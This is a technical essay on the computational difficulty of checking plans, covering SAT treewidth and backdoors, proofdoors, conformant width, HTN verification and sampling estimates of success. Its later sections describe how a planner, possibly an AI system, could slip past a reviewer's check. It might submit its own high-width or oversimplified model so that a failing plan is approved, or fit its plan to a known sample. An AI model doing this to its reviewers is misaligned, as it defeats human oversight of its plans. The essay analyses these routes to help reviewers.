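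The same idea works for satisfiability if we treat two variables as neighbours whenever they share a clause. Samer and Szeider describe an algorithm that arranges overlapping groups of variables in a tree. For each group, it lists the assignments that don't violate any clause. It then works up from the leaves and removes every assignment that has no match in a group below. The formula is satisfiable if any assignment remains at the top. For treewidth $k$, this takes time $2^k$ multiplied by a polynomial in $n$. A similar algorithm counts the satisfying assignments, so when treewidth is low, it is easy both to decide whether a plan always works and to compute its exact chance of success.

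In the formula for a plan check, almost every clause links facts at the same step or at neighbouring steps. The exception is a long clause that encodes the plan failing somewhere, but a few helper variables can break it up. The treewidth is therefore at most about twice the number of facts, however long the plan is. This bound is low enough to help with five facts, but with a hundred, treewidth helps only if the facts themselves are loosely connected. Conformant width is a similar parameter defined specifically for planning.

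### Backdoors

Sometimes only a few variables make a formula hard to solve. In 2003, Williams, Gomes and Selman introduced the idea of a backdoor, a set of variables that can be given values so that the remaining formula is easy. "Easy" means that the formula belongs to some chosen class with a polynomial-time algorithm. In a strong backdoor, every way of setting the variables leaves an easy formula. Given a strong backdoor of size $k$, a checker has to solve at most $2^k$ easy formulas, which takes time $2^k \cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the size of the original formula and $c$ is a constant.

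In a plan check, the facts unknown at the start form a strong backdoor, because propagation settles everything else once they have values, but there may be a much smaller one. Samer and Szeider give an example with one long clause, $x \lor \lnot a_1 \lor \dots \lor \lnot a_n$, and $n$ short ones of the form $\lnot x \lor b_i \lor c_i$. If $x$ is true, the long clause holds and only two-literal clauses remain. If $x$ is false, the short clauses hold and the long one is left with only negated variables. Fast algorithms exist for both cases, so $x$ alone is a backdoor. But a checker that can handle only Horn formulas, whose clauses contain at most one variable without a negation, needs a backdoor with at least $n$ variables.

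A set of variables is a weak backdoor if at least one setting of them leaves an easy, satisfiable formula. A checker can use a weak backdoor to quickly find an initial state from which the plan fails, but not to show that a valid plan is valid.

The checker also has to find the backdoor. For Horn formulas, this is the same task as choosing which machines to switch off, so the branching method above works. The definition of "easy" closest to what solvers do is that propagation alone settles the formula. Under that definition, Samer and Szeider consider it very unlikely that any method finds a backdoor much faster than trying every set of $k$ variables.

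*Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Bilyk, Munduzbaev et al., 2026) settles a question that had been open for more than a decade. It gives an algorithm that finds a strong backdoor of size $k$ to formulas in which the graph connecting each variable to the clauses containing it has no cycles. The algorithm takes time $2^{2^{O(k)}}$ multiplied by the formula's length. Even if the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, a backdoor of ten variables would give a factor of $2^{1024}$, so fixed-parameter tractability doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is practical. Reducing the double exponential would require a faster algorithm for 3-SAT than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic published in October. If the graph may instead have a treewidth of 2 or more, the search is W[1]-hard.

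Backdoors help less with formulas that mix "for all" and "there is", such as those for verifying meta-operators. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Dreier, Ganian and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that solving such formulas in general remains PSPACE-hard even with constant-size backdoors.

### Do industrial formulas have these properties?

Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas*, divide the parameters used to describe formulas into two groups. For rigorous parameters, such as treewidth and backdoor size, there is a proof that low values make a formula easy. Correlative parameters take distinctive values in industrial formulas and correlate with solvers' running time, but nobody has proved that they limit it. Li and colleagues knew of no parameter that was both rigorous and correlative for a large share of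 industrial formulas.

Many industrial formulas that solvers handle quickly have large treewidth, and treewidth alone correlates poorly with solving time. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that industrial formulas often have large backdoors too, and that backdoor size correlates only weakly with solving time. The evidence on backdoors is limited because their size is so hard to compute. Treewidth and backdoor size show that some formulas must be easy, but they don't explain most of the solvers' success.

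### Community structure

The best-known correlative parameter is modularity, which measures how well a graph divides into communities (groups with many links inside them and few between them). It equals the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected if the links were placed at random. A graph made of 100 separate groups of the same size has a modularity of 0.99. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports high modularity in most formulas from applications and no comparable structure in random ones. The clauses that a solver learns gradually destroy these communities, which may partly explain why solvers behave differently on the two kinds of formula.

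*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that high modularity doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy. The construction starts with any formula and adds a new variable $x$, along with the clause $x \lor y \lor z$ for every pair of original variables $y$ and $z$. Setting $x$ to true satisfies all the new clauses, so they don't affect whether the formula is satisfiable, but they link every variable to every other. Combining a hundred copies of this formula, each with different variable names, gives a formula that has a modularity of 0.99 and is satisfiable exactly when the original was.

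That formula is contrived, so Mull and colleagues also studied a random model designed to resemble industrial formulas. The model divides the variables into equal communities and draws each clause either from within one community or from several. They proved that clause-learning solvers need exponential time on almost all unsatisfiable formulas from this model if the number of communities grows more slowly than the tenth root of the number of variables. For a million variables, the tenth root is about four, so the proof covers formulas with few communities. Their experiments suggest the result also holds for many more communities. They add that community structure might still shorten the search without making it polynomial.

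Li and colleagues tried to repair the idea by repeatedly dividing communities into smaller ones, since people tend to design systems in nested modules. They collected 10,869 formulas in five categories and computed 49 features of each, including the sizes of the smallest communities and the number of links between communities. A machine-learning classifier trained on these features identified a formula's category with 99.6 per cent accuracy. A second model, trained on 1,880 formulas, accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the solving time. When they trained it on each category separately, the figure was 74 per cent for verification formulas and 48 per cent for cryptographic ones.

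These numbers are of limited use to a reviewer. Li and colleagues left out every formula that the solver failed to solve within 5,000 seconds, so the second model estimates how long a successful run takes and can't predict which formulas the solver will fail to solve. They also proved that sufficiently strong nested structure rules out large expanders, tightly connected graphs that appear in most proofs that a formula is hard for clause learning, but they didn't prove any upper limit on the running time.

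### The same kind of formula at different sizes

Most of these studies compare unrelated formulas. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, instead measured how solving time grows within a family of formulas generated from the same hardware design. For each of 766 designs from a model-checking competition, they generated one formula for each number of steps from 1 to 100. Each formula encodes whether the design can first reach a forbidden state at that step. Like plan checks, these formulas have one layer of variables per step, but they leave the circuit's inputs open at each step, while a plan fixes its actions. The table shows how many families fell into each pattern of growth, both for a clause-learning solver and for an older kind that backtracks without learning.

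| Growth of solving time | With clause learning | Without clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

These labels come from fitting curves to the measured times, so they may not hold at greater depths. Still, solving time grew at very different rates for formulas from the same source, generated by the same tool. In one family, it grew exponentially for odd numbers of steps and linearly for even ones.

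None of the older parameters that Zhang and colleagues tested could tell the linear families from the exponential ones. Both groups had similar numbers of clauses per variable and high modularity. Both also had treewidths that stayed bounded as the number of steps grew, so an algorithm based on treewidth would scale linearly on all of them. (Singh and colleagues list such formulas among those with large width. The two descriptions are compatible if the width is large for a large circuit but doesn't grow with the number of steps.)

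Singh and colleagues proposed a different parameter, based on how a proof can proceed through a formula. They divide an unsatisfiable formula into consecutive chunks, such as one per step, and write a summary after each chunk. The summary must follow from everything so far, mention only variables that later chunks also use, and be enough to contradict the rest of the formula. The sequence of summaries is called a proofdoor. For the valid four-step plan in the robot example, the summaries could be that the object is in the hand or at l2 after the first step; at l2 or l3, with the hand empty, after the second; at l3 or in the hand after the third; and at l3 after the fourth. Each summary is short and follows easily from the one before.

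If there are $K$ chunks and each summary has at most $c$ clauses, the formula has a resolution proof of size

$$O(n\,3^{w+s}\,K\,c).$$

$w$ measures how tangled each chunk is, and $s$ is the largest number of clauses from the previous summary that any new clause relies on. The last summary can contain at most $s$ clauses. The proof therefore has polynomial size if $w$ and $s$ grow no faster than the logarithm of $n$ and the other two numbers grow no faster than $n$.

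The limit on $s$ excludes the clause-checking plans used to show coNP-hardness, at least if we divide them step by step. After each action, the summary is that either "refuted" is true or the assignment satisfies every clause checked so far. This summary grows by only one clause per action, but the final step requires deriving a contradiction from all the clauses at once, which is the original problem.

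Zhang and colleagues found that the summaries usually stayed the same size in linear families and grew exponentially in most of the exponential families they could test. They also tested whether the solver effectively learned the summaries in order. Among families for which the test finished, it did so in 102 of 133 linear families and 7 of 18 exponential ones with one method of computing the summaries, and in 41 of 48 linear families and 3 of 4 exponential ones with another. Most tests on exponential families timed out, so the evidence about order is weaker than the evidence about size. Some exponential families may also have small summaries that nobody has found.

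Shuffling the clauses and literals in the linear families, and occasionally swapping a variable with its negation, made solving take more than eight times as long on average. Shuffling leaves treewidth and modularity unchanged, so neither can account for the slowdown. The difficulty of a check depends partly on the order in which the solver works through the formula.

Proofdoors don't give a reviewer a quick test for difficulty. Deciding whether a formula has one within given limits is NP-hard, and the guarantee about solvers applies to an idealised solver that always guesses right. The size of the summaries also depends on how the formula is divided into chunks. For the formula stating that $xy$ and $yx$ differ for some pair of $n$-bit numbers, one division gives short summaries, while another requires a summary of at least $2^n$ clauses. Singh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm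 can decide in general whether a family of formulas has polynomial-size proofs.

### Are complexity classes too coarse?

Dalcy argues from the example of treewidth that an NP-hardness result may matter little in practice. Theorists typically prove a problem NP-hard by encoding 3-SAT in it, which ignores whatever structure the problem's natural instances have. Those instances may be easy because they have a low value of the right parameter. Dalcy suggests one might even conjecture that "nature has low treewidth".

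Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a broader version of this argument to dispute the claim that complexity theory will prevent AI systems from being much more capable than people. Someone facing an intractable problem can use randomness, settle for good average performance, specialise in a particular kind of input, accept an approximate answer, or change the problem. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

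A commenter objected to Dalcy that many NP-complete problems, such as $k$-clique, have no parameter that makes them easy. Dalcy answered that every NP-complete problem has one, because we can translate the problem into a probability network and use the network's treewidth. But this parameter may mean nothing in the original problem, and practical instances may not have low values of it. Dalcy's answer therefore leaves open whether the plans people review are easy to check. The hardware formulas suggest that many would be easy and a substantial minority would not, with no obvious difference between the two groups.

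Planners and checkers can both use Gwern's methods, but planners benefit more. A planner can accept a slightly longer tour that still visits every city, whereas a checker that tests only most of the initial states can't establish that the plan works from all of them. Exploiting structure is also riskier for the checker, because the planner's choice of plan affects how much structure the check has.

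Quicksort, Gwern's own example of good average performance, illustrates this risk. It usually needs a few tens of millions of comparisons to sort a million items, but an adversary who can force its worst case can make it perform about 500 billion, however fast it was on past lists. Similarly, even if past plans had low treewidth, the next one may not.

A rule about how people write plans could keep the plans' treewidth low. Another commenter on Dalcy's post cites a 1998 proof by Thorup that the control-flow graph of any C program without "goto" instructions has treewidth below 7. This graph shows the order in which the program's instructions can run. The bound doesn't make such programs easy to verify, because it limits only how their instructions connect and not what they do to the data.

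## How hard are the standard planning problems under uncertainty to check?

A plan may take only a few simulations to check even if it has an enormous number of possible initial states. Palacios and Geffner proved that this happens when a problem's conformant width is small, meaning that few initial uncertainties are jointly relevant to any one goal or precondition. In that case, a plan that works from every initial state on a short list also works from all the others. Most of the problems they tested planners on have a width of 1.

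### How uncertainties combine

The definition of width uses a relation between literals called relevance. A literal $A$ is relevant to a literal $B$ if some action makes $B$ true on condition that $A$ holds, or if $A$ can block an effect that would make $B$ false. If $A$ is relevant to $B$ and $B$ is relevant to $C$, then $A$ is also relevant to $C$. Preconditions don't count towards relevance because a conformant plan may use an action only when its preconditions are certain to hold, so they add no uncertainty to the action's effects.

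Palacios and Geffner take the clauses that describe the uncertain initial state and add a trivial clause, "$p$ or not $p$", for every fact $p$ whose initial value is unknown. A clause is relevant to a goal if all its literals are relevant to that goal.

The width of a goal is the size of the smallest set of these clauses that settles every relevant clause. A set settles a clause if, however we pick one literal from each member of the set within the initial constraints, the picks and the constraints together imply at least one of that clause's literals. The width of a problem is the largest width of any of its goals and preconditions.

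In the robot example, the object is at l1 or l2 but not both. Picking either place settles the object's position, so the width is 1. It would still be 1 if the object could be in any of a thousand places. Now suppose two switches are in unknown positions and the goal depends on both, with some effects requiring a switch to be on and others requiring it to be off. Picking a position for one switch leaves the other's position unknown, so the width is 2.

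### Twenty states instead of a million

A basis is a set of possible initial states such that any plan that works from all of them works from every possible initial state. Palacios and Geffner proved that problems of bounded width have a basis of polynomial size, even if the number of possible initial states is exponential.

In the earlier problem with the facts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, at least one fact is true and action $a_i$ achieves the goal if $x_i$ is true. With $n = 20$, there are $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ possible initial states. The 20 states in which exactly one fact is true form a basis. A plan that works when only $x_3$ is true must contain $a_3$, so it also works when $x_3$ and $x_7$ are both true. The same reasoning covers every other state, so a checker can simulate the plan from only the 20 basis states.

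The general proof uses the same comparison. Suppose that a plan achieves a goal from state $s'$, and that every literal relevant to the goal and true in $s'$ is also true in another state $s$. Then the plan also achieves the goal from $s$, as long as its actions are applicable there. Every condition that helped in the run from $s'$ also holds in the run from $s$, including the conditions that kept the goal from becoming false again. It is therefore enough to check the plan from the states with as few relevant literals as possible. There is one such state for each way of picking literals in the definition of width.

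This also gives a bound on the size of the basis. If a problem has $g$ goals and preconditions, width $w$ and at most $m$ literals in each clause, then there are at most $m^w$ ways of picking literals for each goal or precondition, and the basis needs at most

$$g \cdot m^w$$

states. With $g = 100$ and $m = 20$, this comes to 2,000 states for width 1 and 800,000 for width 3, but about $10^{15}$ for width 10. The guarantee is useful only when the width is very small.

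The basis can be much smaller than this bound. Suppose that each of ten parcels is at one of ten places, and that delivering a parcel depends only on where that parcel is. There are $10^{10}$ possible initial states, but ten of them form a basis. The first has every parcel at the first place, the second has every parcel at the second place, and so on. These ten are enough because, for each parcel, they include every place it could be.

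### In a model of small width, no plan is hard to check

The basis depends on the initial constraints, the actions and the goal, but not on the plan. A reviewer with a fixed model can therefore compute the basis before seeing any plan. Checking a plan then takes one simulation for each basis state, and the time grows linearly with the plan's length.

In a model of small width, then, even a strong planner can't find a plan that overwhelms the checker, because none exists. The planner's choice of steps affects the formula that a SAT solver has to solve, and with it the formula's treewidth, but it doesn't affect the basis.

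One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the initial constraints are in prime implicate form, which means that they include every clause that follows from them, except those that contain a shorter clause that also follows. Without this condition, even deciding whether the goal already holds at the start would be intractable. Most benchmark problems satisfy it or nearly do, because they describe the initial uncertainty with separate statements of the form "exactly one of these is true". Palacios and Geffner's planner, T0, took at most 48 seconds to convert the constraints of any problem it solved. But on the larger instances of the Rao's keys domain, more than 300 initial clauses grew to more than 5,000, and the program ran out of memory.

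The other assumption is that actions are deterministic. Palacios and Geffner can represent an action with several possible outcomes by adding hidden facts to the initial state that determine the outcome. But each repetition of the action needs its own hidden facts, so longer plans involve more uncertainty, and the basis depends on the plan as well as the model.

*Width and Complexity of Belief Tracking in Non-Deterministic Conformant and Contingent Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2012) presents a method that avoids this problem. For each variable that appears in a goal or precondition, the method lists the combinations of values that the variables relevant to it might currently have, and updates the list after every action instead of simulating complete initial states. The list's size is exponential in the number of relevant variables whose values are uncertain, but it does not grow with the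 plan's length.

One of their examples is Ring, in which a robot must lock every window in a ring of rooms without knowing which room it is in or whether each window is open, closed or locked. With 13 rooms, there are $13 \times 3^{13}$, or about 20.7 million, possible initial states. But whether a window ends up locked depends only on that window and the robot's position, so the checker tracks 39 combinations per window, or 507 in total. This remains true if unlocked windows can open or close by themselves whenever the robot moves.

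### The widths of the benchmark problems

Palacios and Geffner computed the width of 15 families of problems, called domains. Ten have width 1, however large the problem. They include Safe, Ring and Logistics, and problems about finding the centre of a grid and disarming bombs in toilets. The table gives examples and the five exceptions.

| Domain | Task | Unknown facts | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
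| Safe | open a safe that has one of $n$ combinations | $n$ | 1 |
| Logistics | deliver $n$ packages, each at one of $m$ places | $nm$ | 1 |
| 1-Dispose, Look-and-Grab | collect $m$ objects from unknown cells of an $n \times n$ grid | $n^2m$ | $m$ |
| Sortnet | choose comparisons that sort any $n$ bits | $n$ | $n$ |
| Adder | build a circuit that adds $n$ pairs of bits | $2n$ | $2n$ |
| Block-Tower | stack $n$ blocks in an unknown arrangement | $(n+1)^2$ | $(n+1)^2$ |

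The last three have the largest possible width, which is the number of unknown facts, because all of these facts interact through the conditions of actions. In Sortnet, for example, a comparison swaps two entries if they are out of order, so any entry can affect what ends up in any position.

A single condition can greatly increase the width. In the Dispose domain, a robot that can hold any number of objects collects them from unknown cells and puts them in a bin. What happens to each object depends only on its own position, so the width is 1. In 1-Dispose, picking up an object has an effect only if the robot's hand is empty. Whether the hand is empty depends on which objects the robot has already found, so every pick depends on the positions of all $m$ objects, and the width is $m$.

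The clause-checking plans used to show coNP-hardness also have maximal width, provided that each variable occurs both with and without a negation. Each action in such a plan makes "refuted" true if the three literals of a clause are false. If a variable $v$ occurs in both forms, then $v$ and its negation are both relevant to "refuted", and so is the trivial clause "$v$ or not $v$". The initial state doesn't connect the variables, so fixing the value of one doesn't constrain the others. The definition of width therefore requires all $n$ trivial clauses, so the width is $n$.

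If the model has an action for every possible three-literal clause, no smaller basis exists either. For any assignment, the plan that runs the actions for all the clauses it satisfies fails from that assignment and no other, because every other assignment makes at least one of those clauses false. Checking the plan with a basis that left out that assignment would wrongly approve it, so the basis must contain all $2^n$ assignments.

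A variable that appears only negated or only unnegated adds nothing to the width. If it is never negated, the worst case for the plan is when the variable is true, so a checker can ignore the states in which it is false. If every variable appears in only one form, a single initial state forms a basis, and the formula is trivially satisfiable.

Maximal width makes a plan hard to check only when there are many unknown facts. A computer can check a set of comparisons for sorting 16 entries by trying all 65,536 patterns of bits.

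### Hard to find but easy to check

Width is a poor predictor of how hard a plan is to find. In Corners-Square, an agent has to reach the centre of a square grid without knowing which of the four corners it started in. It can move one cell in any of four directions, and moving into an edge leaves it where it is, so it has to use the edges to make its position certain before heading for the centre.

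There are only four possible initial states, so any plan takes four simulations to check. But on a grid of 28 by 28 cells, two of the planners that Palacios and Geffner tested, POND and Conformant-FF, found no plan within two hours and 2.1 gigabytes of memory. On a grid of 120 by 120, only T0 succeeded. It took 224 seconds and produced a plan of 3,898 steps, although about 360 would have been enough. Checking that plan means simulating fewer than 16,000 steps in total, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

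UTS Cycle, one of six domains in a 2008 planning competition, is another example. It has width 1, yet none of the three planners solved more than 3 of its 27 problems within 20 minutes. Repeated failures by planners are therefore weak evidence that plans are hard to check.

### What the checks cost

A conformant planner has to check many candidate plans, so each check can take no longer than the planner's total running time. *Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* (Brafman and Hoffmann, 2004) describes one such planner, Conformant-FF, which uses a SAT solver after each action sequence it considers to find out which facts are certain. Brafman and Hoffmann also proved that deciding whether a fact is certain is coNP-complete even after a single action, because one action can have a separate conditional effect for each clause of a formula.

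Brafman and Hoffmann's solver was a naive version of the backtracking search from the 1960s, running on an ordinary PC. Even so, Conformant-FF found a 120-step plan in 71 seconds for a delivery problem with ten cities, ten packages and ten aeroplanes, where each package could be at any of four places in its city. They concluded that the interactions between effects are not too complex in practice, "at least as reflected by our benchmark domains".

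The SAT calls sometimes took a lot of time, though. Conformant-FF also used them to test whether one sequence of actions was at least as good as another from every initial state. When Brafman and Hoffmann turned this test off, the time to find a plan for opening a safe with 70 possible combinations fell from 907 seconds to 156.

Later planners use failed checks to guide the next attempt. *CPCES* (Grastien and Scala, 2020) describes a planner that keeps a small sample of initial states and looks for a plan that works from all of them. It then searches for an initial state from which the plan fails. If it finds one, it adds that state to the sample and tries again. *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning* (Scala and Grastien) describes a planner that also passes each candidate plan to a SAT solver, but allows actions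 with uncertain outcomes.

*Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* (2025), by Fang, Zhan and colleagues, describes a planner, iGC, that repairs a failed plan instead of discarding it. In the paper's example, a robot must reach the centre of a 5-by-5 grid from an unknown starting cell. The planner starts with left, up, left, up, which works from cell (5, 5), but the SAT solver finds that this plan fails from (4, 4). The planner fixes that case by adding right and down at the front, but the solver then finds that the new plan fails from (1, 1). After a second repair, the plan works from all 25 cells, although the planner has considered only three of them.

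The table shows how few states the planner needed on some much larger problems.

| Problem | Possible initial states | States collected | Steps in the plan | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring-13 | 20.7 million | 4 | 59 | 0.14 s |
| look-and-grab-10-1-3 | 1 million | 11 | 292 | 22 s |
| coins-21 | $10^{16}$ | 84 | 1,009 | 24 s |
| to-trash-12-3 | 3 million | 144 | 1,906 | 210 s |

These collected states need not form a basis. In the problem with the facts $x_1$ to $x_n$, a planner might start from the state in which only $x_1$ is true, and its first plan might happen to include every action. It would then finish with a sample of one state. But the plan with only $a_1$ also works from that state, and it fails from most of the others. Only the final SAT check shows that a plan works from every possible starting state, and a reviewer has to repeat that check for each new plan.

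Fang and colleagues measured how long the planner iGC spent on SAT checks in 40 domains. The average time per problem was under a second in 27 domains and above ten seconds in only three. The slowest domain, new-dispose, averaged 54 seconds. These times cover all the candidates that iGC checked to find a valid plan. In another domain, it checked an average of 118.5 candidates in 1.62 seconds, or about 14 milliseconds each.

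Those averages include only problems that iGC and at least one of two rival planners had solved. A separate comparison of different versions of iGC covers harder problems, some of which took much longer to check. Checking took an average of 171 seconds in the retrieve domain and 304 seconds in the reward domain, about nine-tenths of the total time. The plans in these domains had several hundred steps or more. So checking can take up most of the total time, although even here it took only minutes.

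The averages also exclude the 190 of the 1,179 problems that iGC failed to solve. For the domains in which it solved nothing, Fang and colleagues blame the program that reads the input, the underlying planner or the repair procedure, not the SAT checks. They don't give causes for the other failures, some of which may have happened because the checks took too long.

### Plans that must follow a hierarchy

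Hierarchical task network (HTN) plans are also hard to check, even when nothing is uncertain. In HTN planning, the planner starts with large tasks, such as handling an order, and a library of methods for breaking each task into smaller ones. A plan is valid only if its actions can be carried out in sequence and some way of breaking down the tasks produces exactly those actions. A hospital or factory might want such a plan because it limits staff to approved procedures.

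Suppose a warehouse has two orders. The first requires fetch, scan and pack, in that order, and the second requires fetch, pack and scan. The steps of the two orders may be interleaved. A planner submits the sequence fetch, fetch, scan, pack, pack, scan. To accept it, the checker has to assign each step to an order. The first scan must belong to the first order, because the second requires packing before scanning. The last scan then belongs to the second order, and the fetches and packs can be assigned either way. If the sequence were fetch, fetch, scan, scan, pack, pack, no assignment would work.

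This is easy with two orders, but the number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of orders. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) proves that checking is NP-hard even when the tasks only form separate chains like these. Behnke, Höller and Biundo had already shown in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (2015) that the general problem is NP-complete, even if the checker already knows that the actions can be carried out.

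The planner can remove this difficulty by outputting the breakdown of tasks that produced the plan, which is a short proof that a valid plan is valid. The 2020 International Planning Competition required planners to submit this breakdown, which allowed the organisers to check every plan in polynomial time, according to the *Proceedings of the 4th ICAPS Workshop on Hierarchical Planning (HPlan 2021)* (2021). Conformant plans in general have no known short proof of validity.

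Checking is also fast when the methods fix the order of all the steps. The problem is then equivalent to parsing a sentence with a grammar, and the time grows with the cube of the plan's length. A plan of 1,000 steps takes about a billion basic operations, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the library.

Checking a plan becomes much harder if the methods contain variables that can stand for any object. Lin, Olz and colleagues, in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (2024), proved that checking is then PSPACE-hard. They translate an ordinary planning problem into a single task whose arguments record which facts are true. Each method changes the arguments as one action would change the facts. A suitable breakdown of the task exists exactly when the original planning problem has a solution, so checking a plan can be as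 hard as finding one.

Some checkers for plans that come without a breakdown translate the problem into SAT, and others adapt parsing algorithms. More recently, *HTN Plan Verification by Qualitative Temporal Reasoning* (2026) represented the breakdown as a network of constraints on the order of tasks. None of these methods can be fast on every input unless P equals NP.

### Do the benchmarks resemble real plans?

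Researchers wrote these benchmarks to test planners. Of the 50 domains that Fang and colleagues used, 13 come from planning competitions and 34 from papers that presented a planner, including their own. Ten of Palacios and Geffner's 15 domains have width 1, but this is much better evidence of how researchers tend to design test problems than of how often real problems have width 1. The proportion also varies between collections. In the 2008 competition, three of the six domains had a width above 1.

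Published benchmarks may be easier to check than the average planning problem, because people who write test problems usually have a simple reason to believe the solution works, such as that it tries every combination of the safe. The same is true of programmers whose correct code solvers verify easily. Problems whose plans are valid for no simple reason are harder to invent, and most planners would fail to solve them, so few researchers would include them.

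Real problems also have features that increase width. Many involve a shared resource with limited capacity, like the robot's hand in 1-Dispose. If a van has room for one parcel and we don't know which parcels it will find, the positions of all the parcels may affect each collection. Accounts that have to balance resemble Adder, in which every digit can affect later digits.

In other ways, the benchmarks are harder than reality. The planner can't observe anything in them, whereas a worker who can see where the parcels are doesn't need a plan that works for every arrangement. Observations don't always reduce the width, though. In Bonet and Geffner's account, when two unknown variables both affect the same sensor reading, each becomes relevant to the other, because the reading gives information about the two together. For instance, if a scale shows only the total weight of a load, the unknown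 weights of all the parcels on it become relevant to one another.

The benchmark results therefore suggest that, across many domains, large numbers of initial states rarely make a plan hard to check when the uncertainties are separate. Benchmarks can't show how often the uncertainties in real plans are separate. An organisation could find out for its own plans by testing whether a model's width is at most 1, or at most 2, which takes polynomial time once the initial constraints are in the right form.

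### When the planner also supplies the model

The guarantee that no plan is hard to check applies to a fixed model, which a reviewer may not have. A plan from an outside contractor or an AI system may come with its own description of the starting situation and of what each action does.

A planner that chooses the model can also choose its width. It could submit a clause-checking problem or a realistic one with a similar core. It could also change the width without intending any harm, because the width can depend on how an author writes an action. Bonet and Geffner show this with a version of Ring in which the robot needs a key to lock the windows. If locking has no effect without the key, the key's position is relevant to every window and the width is 3. If having the key is a precondition for locking, the width is 2, because the plan must make certain that the robot has the key before it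 tries to lock anything. This choice also affects which plans are valid. A plan that tries to lock a window when the robot might not have the key is always invalid under the second description, but may be valid under the first if the robot locks the window later.

The initial constraints could also make a plan hard to check. A short list of constraints can have an enormous number of consequences, and a reviewer who tries to convert the list to prime implicate form may run out of memory, as T0 did on Rao's keys.

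A model can also be too simple. Suppose a robot can hold only one object, but the planner submits the model for Dispose, in which the robot can hold any number. The width is 1, and a checker quickly approves a plan in which the robot sweeps the whole grid, picks up everything it finds and then goes to the bin. The approval is correct for that model, but the real robot's hand is full after it picks up the first object, so it leaves the others where they are.

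## Is it hard to judge a plan's chance of success?

A plan that fails from a few initial states may still be worth carrying out if those states are unlikely enough, so a reviewer may want to know its probability of success. Computing that probability exactly is PP-hard, as the clause-checking plans show, but anyone who can simulate the plan can estimate it to within one percentage point in about 38,000 runs.

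### How many runs an estimate takes

To estimate a plan's chance of success, a checker repeatedly draws an initial state at random, simulates the plan from it, and records whether the plan reached its goal. If actions have random outcomes, the simulator draws those too. The estimate is the share of runs that succeed.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far off this estimate is likely to be. If $p$ is the true probability of success and $\hat p$ is the share of successes in $n$ independent runs, then

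$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep the chance of an error as large as $\varepsilon$ below $\delta$, it is enough to make

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For an error of 0.01 with 99.9 per cent confidence, this comes to about 38,000. The number of initial states doesn't appear in the formula, so a plan with a thousand unknown facts needs no more runs than a plan with twenty. Confidence is cheap: cutting the risk of a bad estimate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand takes only 11,500 more runs. Precision is expensive, because an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

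The checker must also be able to sample initial states. This is easy if the model gives each fact's probability in terms of earlier facts, since a program can pick their values in that order. It gets harder if the reviewer also knows something that depends on many of these facts, such as that an alarm is sounding. The simplest method discards every sample in which the alarm is silent, which is almost all of them if alarms are rare. If the model is just a list of constraints, finding even one state that satisfies them may be as hard as satisfiability.

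The formula assumes that the checker draws the sample after the planner has settled on a plan. A planner that knew the sample could pick a plan that happens to do well on it. A larger sample protects against this. With a hundred actions to choose from at each step, there are $10^{100}$ plans of fifty steps. About 1.2 million runs per plan, all from the same sample of states, would be enough to make all the estimates accurate to within 0.01 at once, again with 99.9 per cent confidence.

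### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a plan for shutting down a chemical reactor fails only if 20 valves all start closed, and each valve independently has a 50 per cent chance of starting closed. The plan's probability of failure is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A checker that makes 38,000 runs has a 96 per cent chance of seeing no failure. It would then estimate the chance of success at 100 per cent, which is well within the promised error, without having found that the plan can fail.

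If a plan fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent after about $3/p$ runs. The table shows how quickly this number of runs grows as more random bits must take particular values for the plan to fail.

| Bits needed for failure | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,100 | 3 seconds |
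| 20 | 3.1 million | 52 minutes |
| 30 | 3.2 billion | 37 days |
| 40 | 3.3 trillion | 104 years |

By the same calculation, after 38,000 runs without a failure, a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure is below about one in 12,700. An organisation that carries out the plan a thousand times a day could still have a failure about every two weeks. If the probability were one in a million, it would have one about every three years. The difference hardly matters if a failure delays a parcel, but it matters a great deal if it destroys the plant. The calculation doesn't show whether planners tend to produce plans with rare failures.

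A checker that uses the structure of the problem can find failures that sampling would miss. In the earlier problem with the facts $x_1$ to $x_{20}$ and a matching action for each, a plan that leaves out $a_3$ fails from only one of the 1,048,575 possible initial states. Simulating the plan from the 20 states of the basis exposes the failure. But the share of basis states from which the plan fails doesn't measure how likely it is to fail. That share is one in 20, while the probability of failure is about one in a million if all the initial states are equally likely.

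Very small probabilities also depend heavily on the model. Suppose that a power cut closes all 20 valves in one case out of a hundred, and that the valves are otherwise independent. Each valve then starts closed with probability 0.505 instead of 0.5, a difference few people would notice in the data, but the plan's probability of failure rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. Calculating the probability more exactly doesn't help if the model leaves out the power cut.

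### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

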